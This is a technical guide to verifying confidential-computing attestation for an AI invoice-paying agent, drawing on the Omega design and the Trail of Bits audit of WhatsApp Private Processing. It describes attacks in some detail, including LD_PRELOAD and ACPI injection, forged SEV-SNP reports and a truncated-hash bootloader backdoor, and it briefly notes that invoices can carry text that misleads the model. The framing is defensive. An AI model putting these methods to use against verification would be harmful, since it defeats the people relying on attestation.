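1. **Boot.** The firmware and the platform software start through the chain of measurements described earlier.
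2. **GPU.** The platform software checks the GPU's attestation report and sets up an encrypted channel to it.
3. **Platform attestation.** A user sends a nonce. Omega creates a key pair and requests a report from the processor. The report's field for caller-supplied data covers the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of the new public key. After verifying everything, the user completes a key exchange and shares a secret key with Omega.
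4. **Loading.** When a user first requests an application, Omega fetches its code, model, adapters and policy from a registry. It hashes each one and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
5. **Reporting.** After the agent finishes, Omega hashes the user's input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored hashes and a new nonce in one report, which it returns with the result.

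The user doesn't need to repeat step 3 for later requests because the shared key already ties the connection to the attested platform.

Tools are the weakest part of this identity. The paper's threat model requires Omega to measure tools before they influence an agent, but the protocol doesn't list them as a separate measured item. They are covered mainly through the application's code and policy, which specify the tools each agent may call. A policy engine outside the agent then checks every call against rules about its destination, function, arguments and number of repetitions. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time a model request took.

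Omega can't compare memory with a reference value either, because memory changes with use. Instead, Omega encrypts each saved entry and attaches a number from a counter that only goes up, so whoever runs the storage can't alter an entry or restore an old one without detection. These measures don't detect false information that the agent itself saved.

The designers tested a prototype on a server with two 96-core AMD processors and one Nvidia H100. Over 100 runs, attestation took an average of 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for the input and output. Attestation for a first request would take about 26 seconds if these steps ran one after another. Later requests could reuse most of the results, which would reduce the time to about 0.2 seconds.

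To test overall speed, the designers ran agents on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. Omega was 5% to 20% faster per turn than a setup that gave each agent its own confidential virtual machine. It was 7% slower on average than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, neither of which protected the GPU. These comparisons exclude the time Omega spends calculating measurements.

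The prototype also lacked the privilege levels, and the designers ran the tests without trusted boot. They estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes. The results therefore show that the design's overhead is acceptable, but the prototype did not yet have the chain of measurements in step 1 or the hardware barrier that protects it.

The designers also analysed the protocol with the Tamarin prover, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. Their model allows an attacker to read, change and drop any network message. In about 200 seconds, Tamarin proved two properties:

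- After a successful platform attestation, the user shares a key with a genuine Omega instance, and the attacker doesn't know the key.
- If the final report passes, a genuine instance computed the result for that request with the required application, model, data and policy. The attacker knows neither the request nor the result.

The proof assumes that attestation works on the processor and the GPU and that the connection to the registry is secure. It covers the protocol's design, so a bug in Omega's code could still break either property. The paper also assumes that a component behaves as measured once Omega has validated it.

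The bank faces a further obstacle because Omega sends its report to the user who submits the task, which in the invoice case is the customer or the software firm. The bank would have to supply its own nonce and receive the report itself before releasing the credential.

### Two omissions in WhatsApp's private AI service

An audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing shows the damage a gap in the measurements can do. The service runs AI features such as message summaries in TEEs, so that even Meta, WhatsApp's owner, can't read the messages. Before launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review it. Six consultants spent a combined 12 weeks on the review in February 2025, and they assumed that an attacker might be a Meta insider with physical access to the servers.

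*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity. Meta resolved 16 and partly resolved four before launch, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. The remaining eight were of low or informational severity.

The service runs in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. WhatsApp on the user's phone checks the server's measurement and refuses to connect unless an outside company has signed a proof that the measurement is in a public log. Two of the high-severity findings would have let an insider run malicious code and still pass this check.

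**Environment variables (TOB-WAPI-13).** Environment variables are named settings that an operating system passes to a program as it starts. The host supplied the virtual machine with an unmeasured disk of configuration files, one of which set the variables for a service inside the machine. On Linux, the `LD_PRELOAD` variable makes a program load a chosen library before its own code.

An insider could therefore have put a malicious library on the disk, disguised as one of the `.json` files the machine expected, and set `LD_PRELOAD` to point to it. The library would have run with full administrator rights and could have copied users' messages to the attacker. The measurement would have stayed the same because the approved image was still running.

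Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters and contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes.

**ACPI tables (TOB-WAPI-17).** ACPI tables describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. They can contain small programs, which the kernel runs as it sets up each device. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies the tables. AMD's hardware didn't measure them at launch, so a malicious hypervisor could add its own.

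The auditors demonstrated this with a table for a device that didn't exist. The table's set-up routine wrote a marker value to a memory address they had chosen, and they found the marker there inside the virtual machine. An attacker could have used the same method to read or change the machine's memory, again without affecting the measurement.

Meta replaced the bootloader with one that checks the hypervisor's table against an expected hash. The launch measurement covers the expected hash, so an insider who changes that hash also changes the measurement.

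Based on these cases, Trail of Bits recommends measuring every input that a TEE loads or treating it as hostile. Meta now measures the tables. Because an attacker may have written the variables, it accepts only harmless values for them.

The invoice agent could have a simpler version of the same flaw. Suppose the approved image includes a test mode that skips the account-number check, and an environment variable turns it on. The software firm could set the variable and run the image without changing its hash. An auditor who reads only the code might see the test mode and assume that nobody will use it in production.

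Two less severe findings concern the AI files. In one, the servers loaded model weights from Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when a program opens the file (TOB-WAPI-15). A hash would still identify such a file, but a reviewer who assumes weights are only numbers might approve one that contains hidden code. Meta switched to different software for running its models and no longer loads them this way.

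The other finding concerns the hash for a folder of prompts or weights (TOB-WAPI-19). Meta's system hashed each file's contents, put the results in order of file name, and hashed them together:

folder hash = hash(hash(file 1) followed by hash(file 2))

The names themselves weren't part of the hash calculation. Hess and colleagues give the example of a folder with one prompt for long conversations and one for short ones. An insider could rename the long prompt to something the service ignores and give the short prompt the long one's old name. If the alphabetical order stays the same, the folder's hash doesn't change, but the service now uses the short prompt for long conversations.

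Meta left this unresolved. It answered that these files can't run unmeasured code and that its internal controls make the attack harder. That may be adequate for message summaries, but it would not be enough for an agent that moves money, because the wrong prompt could change which invoices the agent pays without running any new code.

### A measurement manifest for the invoice agent

The bank can turn the inventory into a manifest, a file that lists each component with its expected hash or the rule that constrains it. The manifest below is for an agent that hosts its own model in a confidential virtual machine.

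| Item | What the manifest records | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and ACPI tables | The launch measurement, which includes the tables' expected hash | The bank's verifier |
| Kernel and its start-up options | A hash of each | The measured firmware |
| Container image, including the runtime and all scripts | The image's hash | The measured system software that starts the container |
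| Environment variables and other start-up settings | Permitted names and values, with no test mode | A launcher in the measured image |
| Weights, tokenizer and model configuration | A hash of each, in a format that can't contain code | The launcher, before the model loads |
| Adapters | A hash of each, or "none" | The launcher |
| System prompt and guardrail settings | A hash of each file | The launcher |
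| Tools | A hash of the complete set of definitions, including addresses | The launcher at start-up, then the runtime at every call |
| Supplier list | The customer's public key | The runtime, which rejects a list without the customer's signature |
| Other retrieval sources | Permitted addresses | The runtime, which blocks other connections |
| Memory | "None between invoices", or encrypted entries with a counter | The runtime |
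| Invoices | No hash, because anyone can send one | The account-number check in the runtime |

The last row matters because an invoice can contain text that misleads the model, which measurement can't prevent.

The launcher hashes the manifest and extends the result into a register that software can't reset, before it opens any of the files listed. To avoid the file-name problem in the WhatsApp audit, the manifest includes names as well as hashes:

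manifest hash = hash(name 1, hash 1, name 2, hash 2, …)

The bank then receives one hash that changes if the firm replaces any listed file, renames it or loosens a rule. The bank also needs a copy of the manifest, because the hash alone doesn't show which entry has changed. The customer can still add a supplier without new approval from the bank, since the manifest contains the customer's key and not the supplier list.

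## Verifying the platform's signature

The bank receives the manifest hash inside signed evidence. Anyone could write the correct hash into a file, so before comparing the hash, the bank's verifier has to establish that a genuine processor signed the evidence and that the processor's firmware has no known flaw that would let someone forge the evidence.

Suppose the invoice agent's confidential virtual machine runs on an AMD server processor and has just sent the bank an SEV-SNP report.

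### Checking one SEV-SNP report

The AMD Secure Processor, a small processor on the same chip as the main cores, writes and signs the report, which is about a kilobyte long. The signature depends on three levels of keys, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family. The intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's own key, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The Secure Processor uses the VCEK to sign the report.

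The verifier works through the report in this order.

1. It reads the chip's identifier, the processor family and the TCB version from the report. It uses them to download the chip's certificate, the intermediate certificate and a revocation list from AMD's server.
2. It checks that AMD's root certificate matches a copy stored in the verifier, that the root key signed the intermediate certificate, and that the intermediate key signed the chip's certificate. It also checks the expiry dates. A verifier that downloaded the root certificate afresh each time could receive a false one from an attacker on the network.
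3. It checks that AMD has not revoked any of these certificates.
4. It hashes the first 672 bytes of the report with SHA-384 and uses the chip's public key to check the signature that follows them.
5. It confirms that the debug bit in the report's policy field is 0. In debug mode, the hypervisor can ask the secure processor to decrypt the virtual machine's memory, which would give the cloud company the agent's keys.
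6. It compares the TCB version with the bank's minimum.
7. It checks that the field for caller-supplied data contains the expected hash of the bank's nonce and the agent's public key.

After step 4, the bank knows only that an AMD chip's key signed these bytes. A verifier that stopped there would accept a report from a machine in debug mode, or one that somebody else had requested for another purpose.

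The policy field has other bits that block particular attacks. One forbids a type of add-on memory device that could help an attacker tamper with the machine's memory. Another makes the processor hide even the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, because patterns in it can leak data. WhatsApp's app checked only three of the policy settings (TOB-WAPI-9), and Meta told Hess and colleagues that its kernel didn't yet support the rest. The bank should find out what the cloud company's machines support before it writes its policy, or it may reject all the machines.

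### Why the verifier can't take the version from the report

On AMD's Milan and Genoa processor generations, the TCB version combines four numbers, one each for the secure processor's bootloader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the microcode, which is low-level code that controls the main cores. AMD raises a number when it fixes a security flaw, and verifiers can use its bulletins to decide which versions to require. For example, one entry in AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* calls for a microcode version of at least 4E (78 in decimal).

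The version appears in both the report and the chip's certificate, and the two match on an honest machine. The table shows a mismatch, using made-up numbers.

| Component | Bank's minimum | Version in the report | Version in the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| Secure processor's operating system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SEV-SNP firmware | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Microcode | 72 | 78 | 60 |

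An attacker has taken over old firmware on this chip. Because the firmware fills in the report, it can claim to be version 10. But it can't sign with the key for version 10, for a reason that Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, set out in detail. Each chip has a secret root seed, fixed during manufacture. As the chip starts, it hashes the seed repeatedly:

seed 254 = hash(seed 255), seed 253 = hash(seed 254), and so on

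Here seed 255 is the root. A bootloader at version 10 receives seed 10, which is the root hashed 245 times, and one at version 3 receives seed 3, which is the root hashed 252 times. The version 10 bootloader can hash its seed seven more times to get seed 3, but the version 3 bootloader would have to reverse the hash to get seed 10. The chip repeats the process for the other components, and the signing key depends on the final result.

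The attacker's signature therefore verifies only against the certificate for the old version. AMD signed that certificate, so the attacker can't change the version number in it. A verifier that compares this number with the bank's minimum will refuse the machine, while one that reads only the report will accept it.

WhatsApp's app read only the report and didn't compare it with the certificate (TOB-WAPI-8, high severity). Hess and colleagues describe how a Meta insider could have exploited this. The insider gets an AMD chip with an early bootloader and loads malicious firmware through a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. The firmware signs a report containing the approved image's measurement, the latest version numbers and the insider's own connection key. WhatsApp accepts the report, and the insider can read the user's messages. Meta has since changed the app to compare the report with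 the certificate. According to Trail of Bits, the minimum versions are now in the app's source code.

The verifier has to compare the components one by one. The report packs them into a single large number, and if the verifier compares only that number, a high value for one component can hide an old version of another. Newer processors add a fifth component, so the layout depends on the processor family.

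A report contains both the version the machine is running and the version whose key signed the report. After an update, the signing version can lag behind the running version while AMD publishes new certificates. If the bank raises its minimum version on the day of a bulletin, it may refuse machines that the cloud company has already fixed. For a payment credential, a short outage seems better than accepting the old key, but the bank should expect it.

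### Intel, TPM and Nvidia evidence

The same questions apply to other hardware, but the verifier finds the answers in different places.

| Evidence | What signs it | How to tell whether firmware is current | Debug check | Caller-supplied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP report | The chip's VCEK | Version in the chip's certificate | A policy bit | 64 bytes |
| Intel TDX quote | A key held by Intel's quoting enclave, which the chip's own key certifies | Intel's signed list of versions and their status | An attribute bit | 64 bytes |
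| TPM quote | The TPM's attestation key | Boot measurements in the registers | None for the machine | A field for the nonce |
| Nvidia GPU report | The GPU's own key | Firmware and driver versions | Confidential mode must be on | A nonce |

With Intel, the bank has to decide how to treat a genuine machine that has a status such as "out of date" in the signed list. A TPM quote has no equivalent of the SEV-SNP debug bit because a TPM doesn't isolate the machine's memory. The verifier also has to use the encrypted-secret test described earlier to connect the TPM's attestation key to the manufacturer's certificate.

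It is easy to collect GPU evidence and never verify it. WhatsApp's service ran its language models on Nvidia GPUs without verifying their attestation (TOB-WAPI-28), another high-severity finding that Meta has since fixed.

### Who performs the checks

The seven steps assume that the bank carries them out itself, which is type A in the MITRE draft's classification. The bank then trusts AMD to make sound chips, protect its root key and certify only genuine hardware. It still downloads certificates from AMD's server, but a compromised server could only withhold them, because a forged certificate would lack AMD's signature.

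With a token from the cloud company (type B), the bank can check the signature, but it may not be able to tell how carefully the company's service examined the report. The token would look the same if the service made WhatsApp's mistake with the TCB version.

A token from the chip maker's service (type C) has the same limitation. The bank already trusts Nvidia, for instance, to build the GPU, but using the token means also relying on an online service that an intruder could break into or an employee could misconfigure.

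Spina and colleagues require a machine's attestation metadata to state the type of each piece of evidence, so that a relying party can refuse any type it doesn't accept. A bank that prefers type A but receives a token can also ask for the original report, repeat the checks itself, and use the token only for convenience.

### Attacks through the memory

Even a perfect verifier depends on the processor's reports being accurate. Researchers have found ways to extract signing keys, which let an attacker sign any claim on any computer. They have also found ways to make a genuine processor sign false claims by corrupting the data it relies on.

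BadRAM exploits the way a memory module reports its size to the processor. If the module reports twice its real size, two addresses can lead to the same memory, and an attacker can use one to get around the protection on the other. AMD responded with a firmware check for duplicate addresses at start-up. The attestation report now has a bit showing that the machine completed the check, and the bank should require that bit to be set.

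Battering RAM gets past the start-up check with an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and the memory that creates the duplicate addresses after the check has run. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it will not release any mitigation because the attack needs physical access.

WireTap and TEE.fail use interposers to record the encrypted traffic between processor and memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, so an attacker can learn secrets from the repetitions. WireTap recovered the attestation key of an Intel SGX server. TEE.fail extended the method to newer DDR5 memory. According to Shen and Qin, it extracted the key that certifies a TDX machine's quotes. It also defeated the AMD feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor. With the Intel key, an attacker can produce a valid quote for any image without running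 it anywhere. According to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD again planned no mitigation. Intel also treats such attacks as out of scope.

### Attacks from software alone

Three 2026 papers from ETH Zurich describe attacks that break SEV-SNP without physical access to the hardware. The parts of an AMD processor exchange data over an internal network called the Infinity Fabric. SEV-SNP treats the hypervisor and the machine's start-up firmware as hostile, yet both can still change some of the network's settings. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* identifies this as the weakness the attacks share.

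In *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), malicious start-up firmware diverts the secure processor's writes while SEV-SNP is starting. The table that records which memory belongs to which virtual machine is then wrong from the beginning, and the secure processor doesn't detect the error. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) requires control of only the hypervisor, which makes the secure processor change protected settings on its behalf in 1 to 25 milliseconds. In *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), the hypervisor makes the secure processor work from out-of-date data and can then alter the record that holds a virtual machine's measurement and policy.

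All three attacks can turn on debug mode in a virtual machine that should not allow it. The report can therefore show debug mode as off and pass all seven steps while the cloud company reads the agent's keys.

AMD accepted these attacks as vulnerabilities and assigned them official identifiers, but it describes two of them as less serious than the researchers do. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* says that exploiting Staleus in practice depends on precise timing, whereas Schlüter and Shinde report that it succeeded every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the severity of Fabricked at 5.9 out of 10 and lists no loss of confidentiality, although Schlüter and colleagues could read the victim's memory. In both cases, the bank should assume that an attacker can do what the researchers demonstrated.

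An older flaw is worse because the TCB check can't detect it. In their BadFuse attack, Shen and Qin used only software to extract the root seed on Milan, the first AMD generation with SEV-SNP. Every firmware version's key comes from that seed, so an attacker who has it can forge a report for any version, with a matching certificate from AMD. In a reply that they reproduce, AMD said no action was necessary because the attack depends on an earlier flaw that it had already disclosed. A verifier still can't tell a forged report from a real one.

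The table compares all eight attacks. The costs are the researchers' approximate figures for equipment.

| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | Cost | What the attacker gets | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | The memory modules, or in some cases software alone | $10 | Protected memory and false attestation | Start-up check in firmware |
| Battering RAM | AMD SEV-SNP and Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical | $50 | Protected memory, despite the start-up check | Out of scope |
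| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical | Under $1,000 | An attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and secrets from AMD machines | Out of scope |
| Fabricked | AMD Zen 5 | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | No equipment | Protected memory and forged reports | Firmware fixes |
| BreakFAST | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor | No equipment | Forged reports and debug mode | Firmware fixes |
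| Staleus | AMD Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Hypervisor | No equipment | Protected memory and debug mode | Accepted as in scope; advisory issued |
| BadFuse | AMD Milan (Zen 3) | Control of the host and its firmware storage | No equipment | The root seed, and so reports for any version | No action |

Intel appears less often in the software rows, but this is weak evidence that its design is safer. Staleus doesn't apply to TDX, which has no separate secure processor like AMD's. But Schlüter and colleagues also looked at how Intel checks its internal network and gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented.

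The software attacks make the minimum TCB version an urgent part of the bank's policy. AMD is delivering many fixes through server makers, including those for BreakFAST, which AMD (2026) covers in its May bulletin. A cloud company may install them weeks later. Newer attestation reports also list which mitigations were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now. The bank should check this list as well as the version, because a machine can run new firmware without a particular mitigation in place.

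The minimum will need frequent changes. The Hacker News has reported two further attacks on AMD servers, Mior and Skyfall. AMD scheduled platform firmware for Mior in December 2026 and for Skyfall in November 2026. In September, The Hacker News also reported DDRop, which affects both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

Setting a minimum version won't help with Milan, but the bank can exclude that generation by rejecting any certificate chain that passes through Milan's intermediate key, since a seed from a Milan chip can't produce a certificate under another family's key. Hess and colleagues had already recommended Genoa or later because researchers had extracted keys from earlier chips by disturbing their power supply.

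### Whether physical attacks should count

AMD excludes physical attacks on the grounds that SEV-SNP protects against software attacks by a compromised hypervisor, a remote administrator or another customer on the same machine, none of which can attach a circuit board. Physical tampering requires a person inside a guarded building, and cameras, locks and staff checks can guard against that. Asad and colleagues argue that the interposer attacks "confirm rather than refute" AMD's decision, because the attacks show what physical possession makes possible.

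They also acknowledge that the company running the hypervisor usually owns the building too, so SEV-SNP customers have to distrust it as the hypervisor's operator but trust it to keep the servers physically secure. Critics, including Hess and colleagues in the WhatsApp audit, argue that this gives up much of what the technology promises, because a hostile operator has physical access to the servers and can easily afford the $50.

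AMD doesn't strictly limit its fixes to attacks within its threat model either. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD released fixes for it in December 2025.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a server in a known, well-guarded data centre, but nothing in the seven steps shows that the server is in one. The certificate chain proves that AMD made the chip but doesn't identify its owner. The software firm could buy an AMD or Intel server, extract a key in its own office, and send the bank perfect evidence for an agent with no account-number check. The cloud company's guards couldn't prevent this, because the cloud company would not be involved. The more pressing problem for the bank is that it accepts evidence from any genuine chip in the world.

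### Known chips, location and custody

WhatsApp had the same problem (TOB-WAPI-10, high severity). Its app accepted a report from any AMD chip, although keys from compromised chips were freely available online and AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips. A Meta insider could have used one of these keys without attacking any hardware.

The remedy is for the relying party to keep a list of the chips it accepts. The verifier must read the chip's identifier from the certificate, because an attacker with a stolen key can write any identifier into the report. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta set up an authority to issue each approved server a certificate naming its chip, and enter every certificate in a public log. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised hosts in an external log and plans host attestation that outsiders can verify cryptographically. Trail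 of Bits rated the issue partially resolved.

For the invoice agent, the cloud company would have to supply the list, and it may be reluctant, since some providers dislike letting customers identify individual chips. AMD offers these providers an alternative signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), whose certificate leaves out the chip's identifier. Asad and colleagues consider the VLEK and the VCEK equally good proof of genuine AMD hardware. Hess and colleagues advise against the VLEK because an insider could extract it from one compromised chip that never appeared on any list. If the bank is worried about stolen keys, Hess and colleagues have the stronger argument, and the bank should insist on the VCEK.

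A list of identifiers also doesn't show where the chips are. An SEV-SNP report has no location field, so someone who knows where the chip is has to vouch for its location. The cloud company could sign a statement that a particular chip is in a particular data centre, and the bank would match that statement against the chip's certificate.

Response times offer a rough check on where an answer came from. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds of the request came from at most about 200 kilometres away. But an attacker who had extracted the signing key could answer just as quickly from an ordinary computer near the bank.

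Custody covers what happens to a listed chip before and after installation. Hess and colleagues suggest these measures:

- Security staff and outside reviewers inspect new hardware on arrival, and security staff watch its installation.
- The servers stay in locked enclosures with tamper-evident seals, whose serial numbers only the security staff know.
- Each server keeps the private key for its host certificate in memory that loses its contents without power, and a switch cuts the power if anyone opens the enclosure.
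- The host certificates last about a day, so a server that fails an inspection soon drops off the list.

How much of this checking the bank needs depends on whom it distrusts. If it trusts the cloud company but not the software firm, the cloud company's own list of chips is enough to shut out a server in the firm's office. If it also distrusts the cloud company, an outside inspector has to check the list and the seals, because a company willing to tamper with a chip would also be willing to list it. If the cloud company refuses inspection, the bank can still limit its losses by issuing credentials that cover only small payments.

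## Building the registry of approved images

When the platform's signature is valid, the bank knows that a genuine processor reported a particular measurement. Its verifier then checks whether that measurement is on the allow-list, which contains the measurements the bank accepts. Somebody has to put each measurement on that list, so the check can be no more reliable than the process for adding them.

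The bank should keep this list separate from the image registry, the store from which machines download images, because anyone who can write to the list can approve any image. An intruder who can write only to the image registry can upload an altered agent, but its measurement won't be on the list.

### One release, from review to withdrawal

Suppose the software firm wants to replace version 4.2 of the invoice agent with version 4.3, which reads a new invoice format. The bank relies on an independent auditor to approve releases.

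1. **Source review.** The auditor reads the changes and confirms that the account-number check still runs on every invoice. It records the commit, an identifier that the firm's version-control system calculates from the exact source files.
2. **Build.** An automated build service fetches that commit and produces the container image. It signs a record of what it built and from which source.
3. **Image digest.** The build service hashes the finished image.
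4. **Signature.** The software firm signs the digest to mark the image as its release.
5. **Reference values.** The auditor checks the build record, works out what a machine running the image should report, and signs those measurements with an expiry date.
6. **Publication.** The auditor enters the signed values in a public log. The bank's verifier downloads them, checks the signature and the log entry, and adds them to the allow-list.
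7. **Expiry.** After the expiry date, the verifier refuses version 4.3 unless the auditor has renewed the approval.
8. **Withdrawal.** If someone finds a serious flaw sooner, the auditor adds the version to a signed revocation list, and the verifier stops accepting it.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) gives figures for the last two steps. Meta releases a new base image for its virtual machines every week, and each image's approval lasts for weeks. Approvals of AI models last for months because the models change less often. Meta publishes a revocation list every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours.

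Meta's servers supply the revocation list to the WhatsApp app as part of their evidence. An insider could therefore hold back the newest list and keep using a withdrawn image for up to a day. The bank's verifier can shorten this delay by downloading the list directly from the auditor. If it can't reach the auditor, it should refuse all agents once its copy expires.

Trail of Bits' audit *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) found that the WhatsApp app accepted log proofs of any age, so approvals didn't expire (TOB-WAPI-21). An insider could have brought back an old image with a published flaw, and the app would have connected to it.

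### Why the policy has to name a digest

People usually refer to a container image by a tag, such as `invoice-agent:4.3`. The image registry maps each tag to an image, and anyone with write access can move the tag to a different image. If the bank's policy approves the tag, the software firm can pass the review and then move the tag to an image without the account-number check. The new image would still comply with the policy.

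Unlike a tag, a digest can't be moved to a different image. The image registry stores a small file that lists the hashes of the image's layers and settings, and the digest is the hash of that file. Changing any file in the image changes a layer's hash, which changes the digest. The policy should therefore name the image in the form `invoice-agent@sha256:` followed by the digest. The tag can stay in the documentation for people to read.

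A firm may publish versions of an image for several types of processor under one tag. The tag then points to an index, and the index and each version have different digests. The auditor has to list the digest that the agent's machine will report, or the verifier will reject a good image.

### Linking the container to the launch measurement

A confidential virtual machine usually loads the container after launch, so the container digest and the launch measurement cover different things.

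| | Container digest | SEV-SNP launch measurement |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The image's files and settings | The virtual machine's initial memory and processor state |
| Who calculates it | The build service, and later the machine that loads the image | AMD's secure processor |
| Hash function | Usually SHA-256 | SHA-384 |
| What changes it | Any change to the agent's files | A change to the firmware, the kernel or the number of virtual processors |

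The auditor can't convert one value into the other, so it has to approve both. The virtual machine also needs a chain of checks that connects the two values, such as the one Meta builds.

1. The launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small temporary file system.
2. The temporary file system contains the hash of the main file system and checks it.
3. The main file system contains a package loader. This program copies the container from a folder that the host can write to, hashes it, and compares the hash with the approved value.
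4. An attestation agent, also in the main file system, collects the container's measurement and log proof in a bundle. It puts a hash of the bundle in the caller-supplied field of the processor's report.

The verifier has to check the launch measurement first. If the measurement is on the list, the package loader and attestation agent are the approved ones, and the verifier can rely on the bundle. If the base image is unapproved, the bundle could contain any container digest.

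The chain also depends on containers not escaping into the surrounding virtual machine. Trail of Bits warned Meta that a malicious container that escaped could produce reports with false container measurements. The firm advised checking the log proof before loading a container, so that an attacker would first have to publish the malicious one.

A check is also useless if the software starts even when the check fails. In an earlier version of Meta's system, one service checked the models and prompts against the log before the main service started (TOB-WAPI-23). When the auditors altered a file, the first service reported an error and failed, but the main service started anyway. Meta fixed this, and the bank's auditor should run the same test.

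The invoice agent's container digest is already in the measurement manifest, so the allow-list can store pairs of a launch measurement and a manifest hash. If the firm approved the two separately, it could run a new agent on an old base image with known flaws.

### Signatures, build records and lists of parts

The auditor's approval rests on several signed documents, each of which supports a narrower claim than its name may suggest.

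**Sigstore** is an open-source project for signing software. In its most common mode, the build service logs in with an existing identity, such as its account on a code-hosting site. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key for about ten minutes. The build service signs the image digest and then discards the key, so the firm has no long-lived key to steal. A public log records the signature.

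Anyone can get a Sigstore signing certificate, so a verifier that checks only for a valid signature would accept an image signed by a stranger. The policy therefore has to specify which signer identity to accept. Spina and colleagues require a signature from a trusted build key and separately check that the image digest is on the allow-list.

**in-toto** is a format for signed statements about how software was produced. Each statement identifies a file by its digest and makes a claim about it, such as "this build service produced it from this commit". **SLSA** (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets requirements for these build records, called provenance. Build level 1 requires a record to exist, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build's own scripts.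 The bank should ask for level 3 because the software firm writes those scripts and could otherwise use them to forge a record.

A **software bill of materials** (SBOM) lists the components in an image and their versions. Spina and colleagues require a check that the loaded components and versions match this list. Comparing the list with a database of known flaws is optional in their draft, but it would help the bank's auditor find which approvals to withdraw when a library turns out to be unsafe. Akkus and Rimac (2026), in *CACTEE*, point out that such lists help establish responsibility after an incident but don't prevent one.

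**CoRIM** (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) is an IETF format for sending reference values to a verifier. A CoRIM file describes an environment, such as a confidential virtual machine from a particular supplier, and lists the measurements to expect from it. The supplier signs the file and can include a validity period. Without a common format, the bank would have to copy hashes by hand or write a separate converter for each supplier.

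| Document | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Image signature | The named identity signed this digest | That the image is safe, or which source it came from |
| SLSA provenance | The build service recorded this source for this digest | That the source is harmless, or that nobody had compromised the service |
| SBOM | The signer listed these components | That the list is complete, or that the components have no flaws |
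| CoRIM file | The signer expects these measurements from this environment | That the software behind the measurements is any good |

A firm could produce all four documents for an agent that has no account-number check. Only the source review in step 1 would catch the omission.

### Rebuilding the image to check it

Provenance is reliable only if the build service is honest. A reproducible build lets the auditor check the image without relying on that service. The same source, tools and settings always produce the same file, byte for byte, so the auditor can rebuild the image on its own computer and compare digests.

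Most builds aren't reproducible unless somebody has worked to make them so. Build tools often write the current time or the name of a folder into their output. A script that downloads the newest version of a library may give a different result a week later.

Confidential virtual machine images are especially hard to reproduce because they contain a whole operating system. The Linux kernel normally records when and where it was compiled, and tools that create file systems assign random identifiers. Some components, such as GPU drivers, may come without complete source code. Any difference in what the launch measurement covers changes the whole measurement, and the auditor can't tell from the two hashes whether the cause is a harmless timestamp or a backdoor.

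The WhatsApp audit shows what can go wrong without reproducible builds. In TOB-WAPI-18, a high-severity finding, Trail of Bits reported that Meta had neither reproducible builds nor a verifiable SBOM. Someone compiled the bootloader by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from an internal storage folder. The rest of the image combined public packages with Meta's own compiled programs. Changing one instruction in one program could have been enough to add a backdoor.

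The auditors described an attack by a single engineer. The normal bootloader checks all 32 bytes of the hash of each file it loads. The engineer swaps in a version that checks only the first four bytes, alongside a legitimate update. Colleagues expect the launch measurement to change, so they approve the new one and publish it in the log. Tests show nothing unusual, because the altered bootloader still accepts all the genuine files.

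The engineer then needs a malicious file whose hash starts with the same four bytes. Four bytes have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so at ten million attempts per second the search would take about seven minutes on average. Matching all 32 bytes is impossible in practice. The engineer's file gives full administrator access to a virtual machine that still has the approved launch measurement.

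Trail of Bits recommended automating builds from reviewed source code and having two people from independent teams approve each new measurement. One would be responsible for the change, and the other would confirm that the measurement came from the automated build. Meta introduced automated builds with provenance checks and said it was working towards reproducibility. Trail of Bits rated the issue partially resolved, and in April 2026 it still described full reproducibility as challenging.

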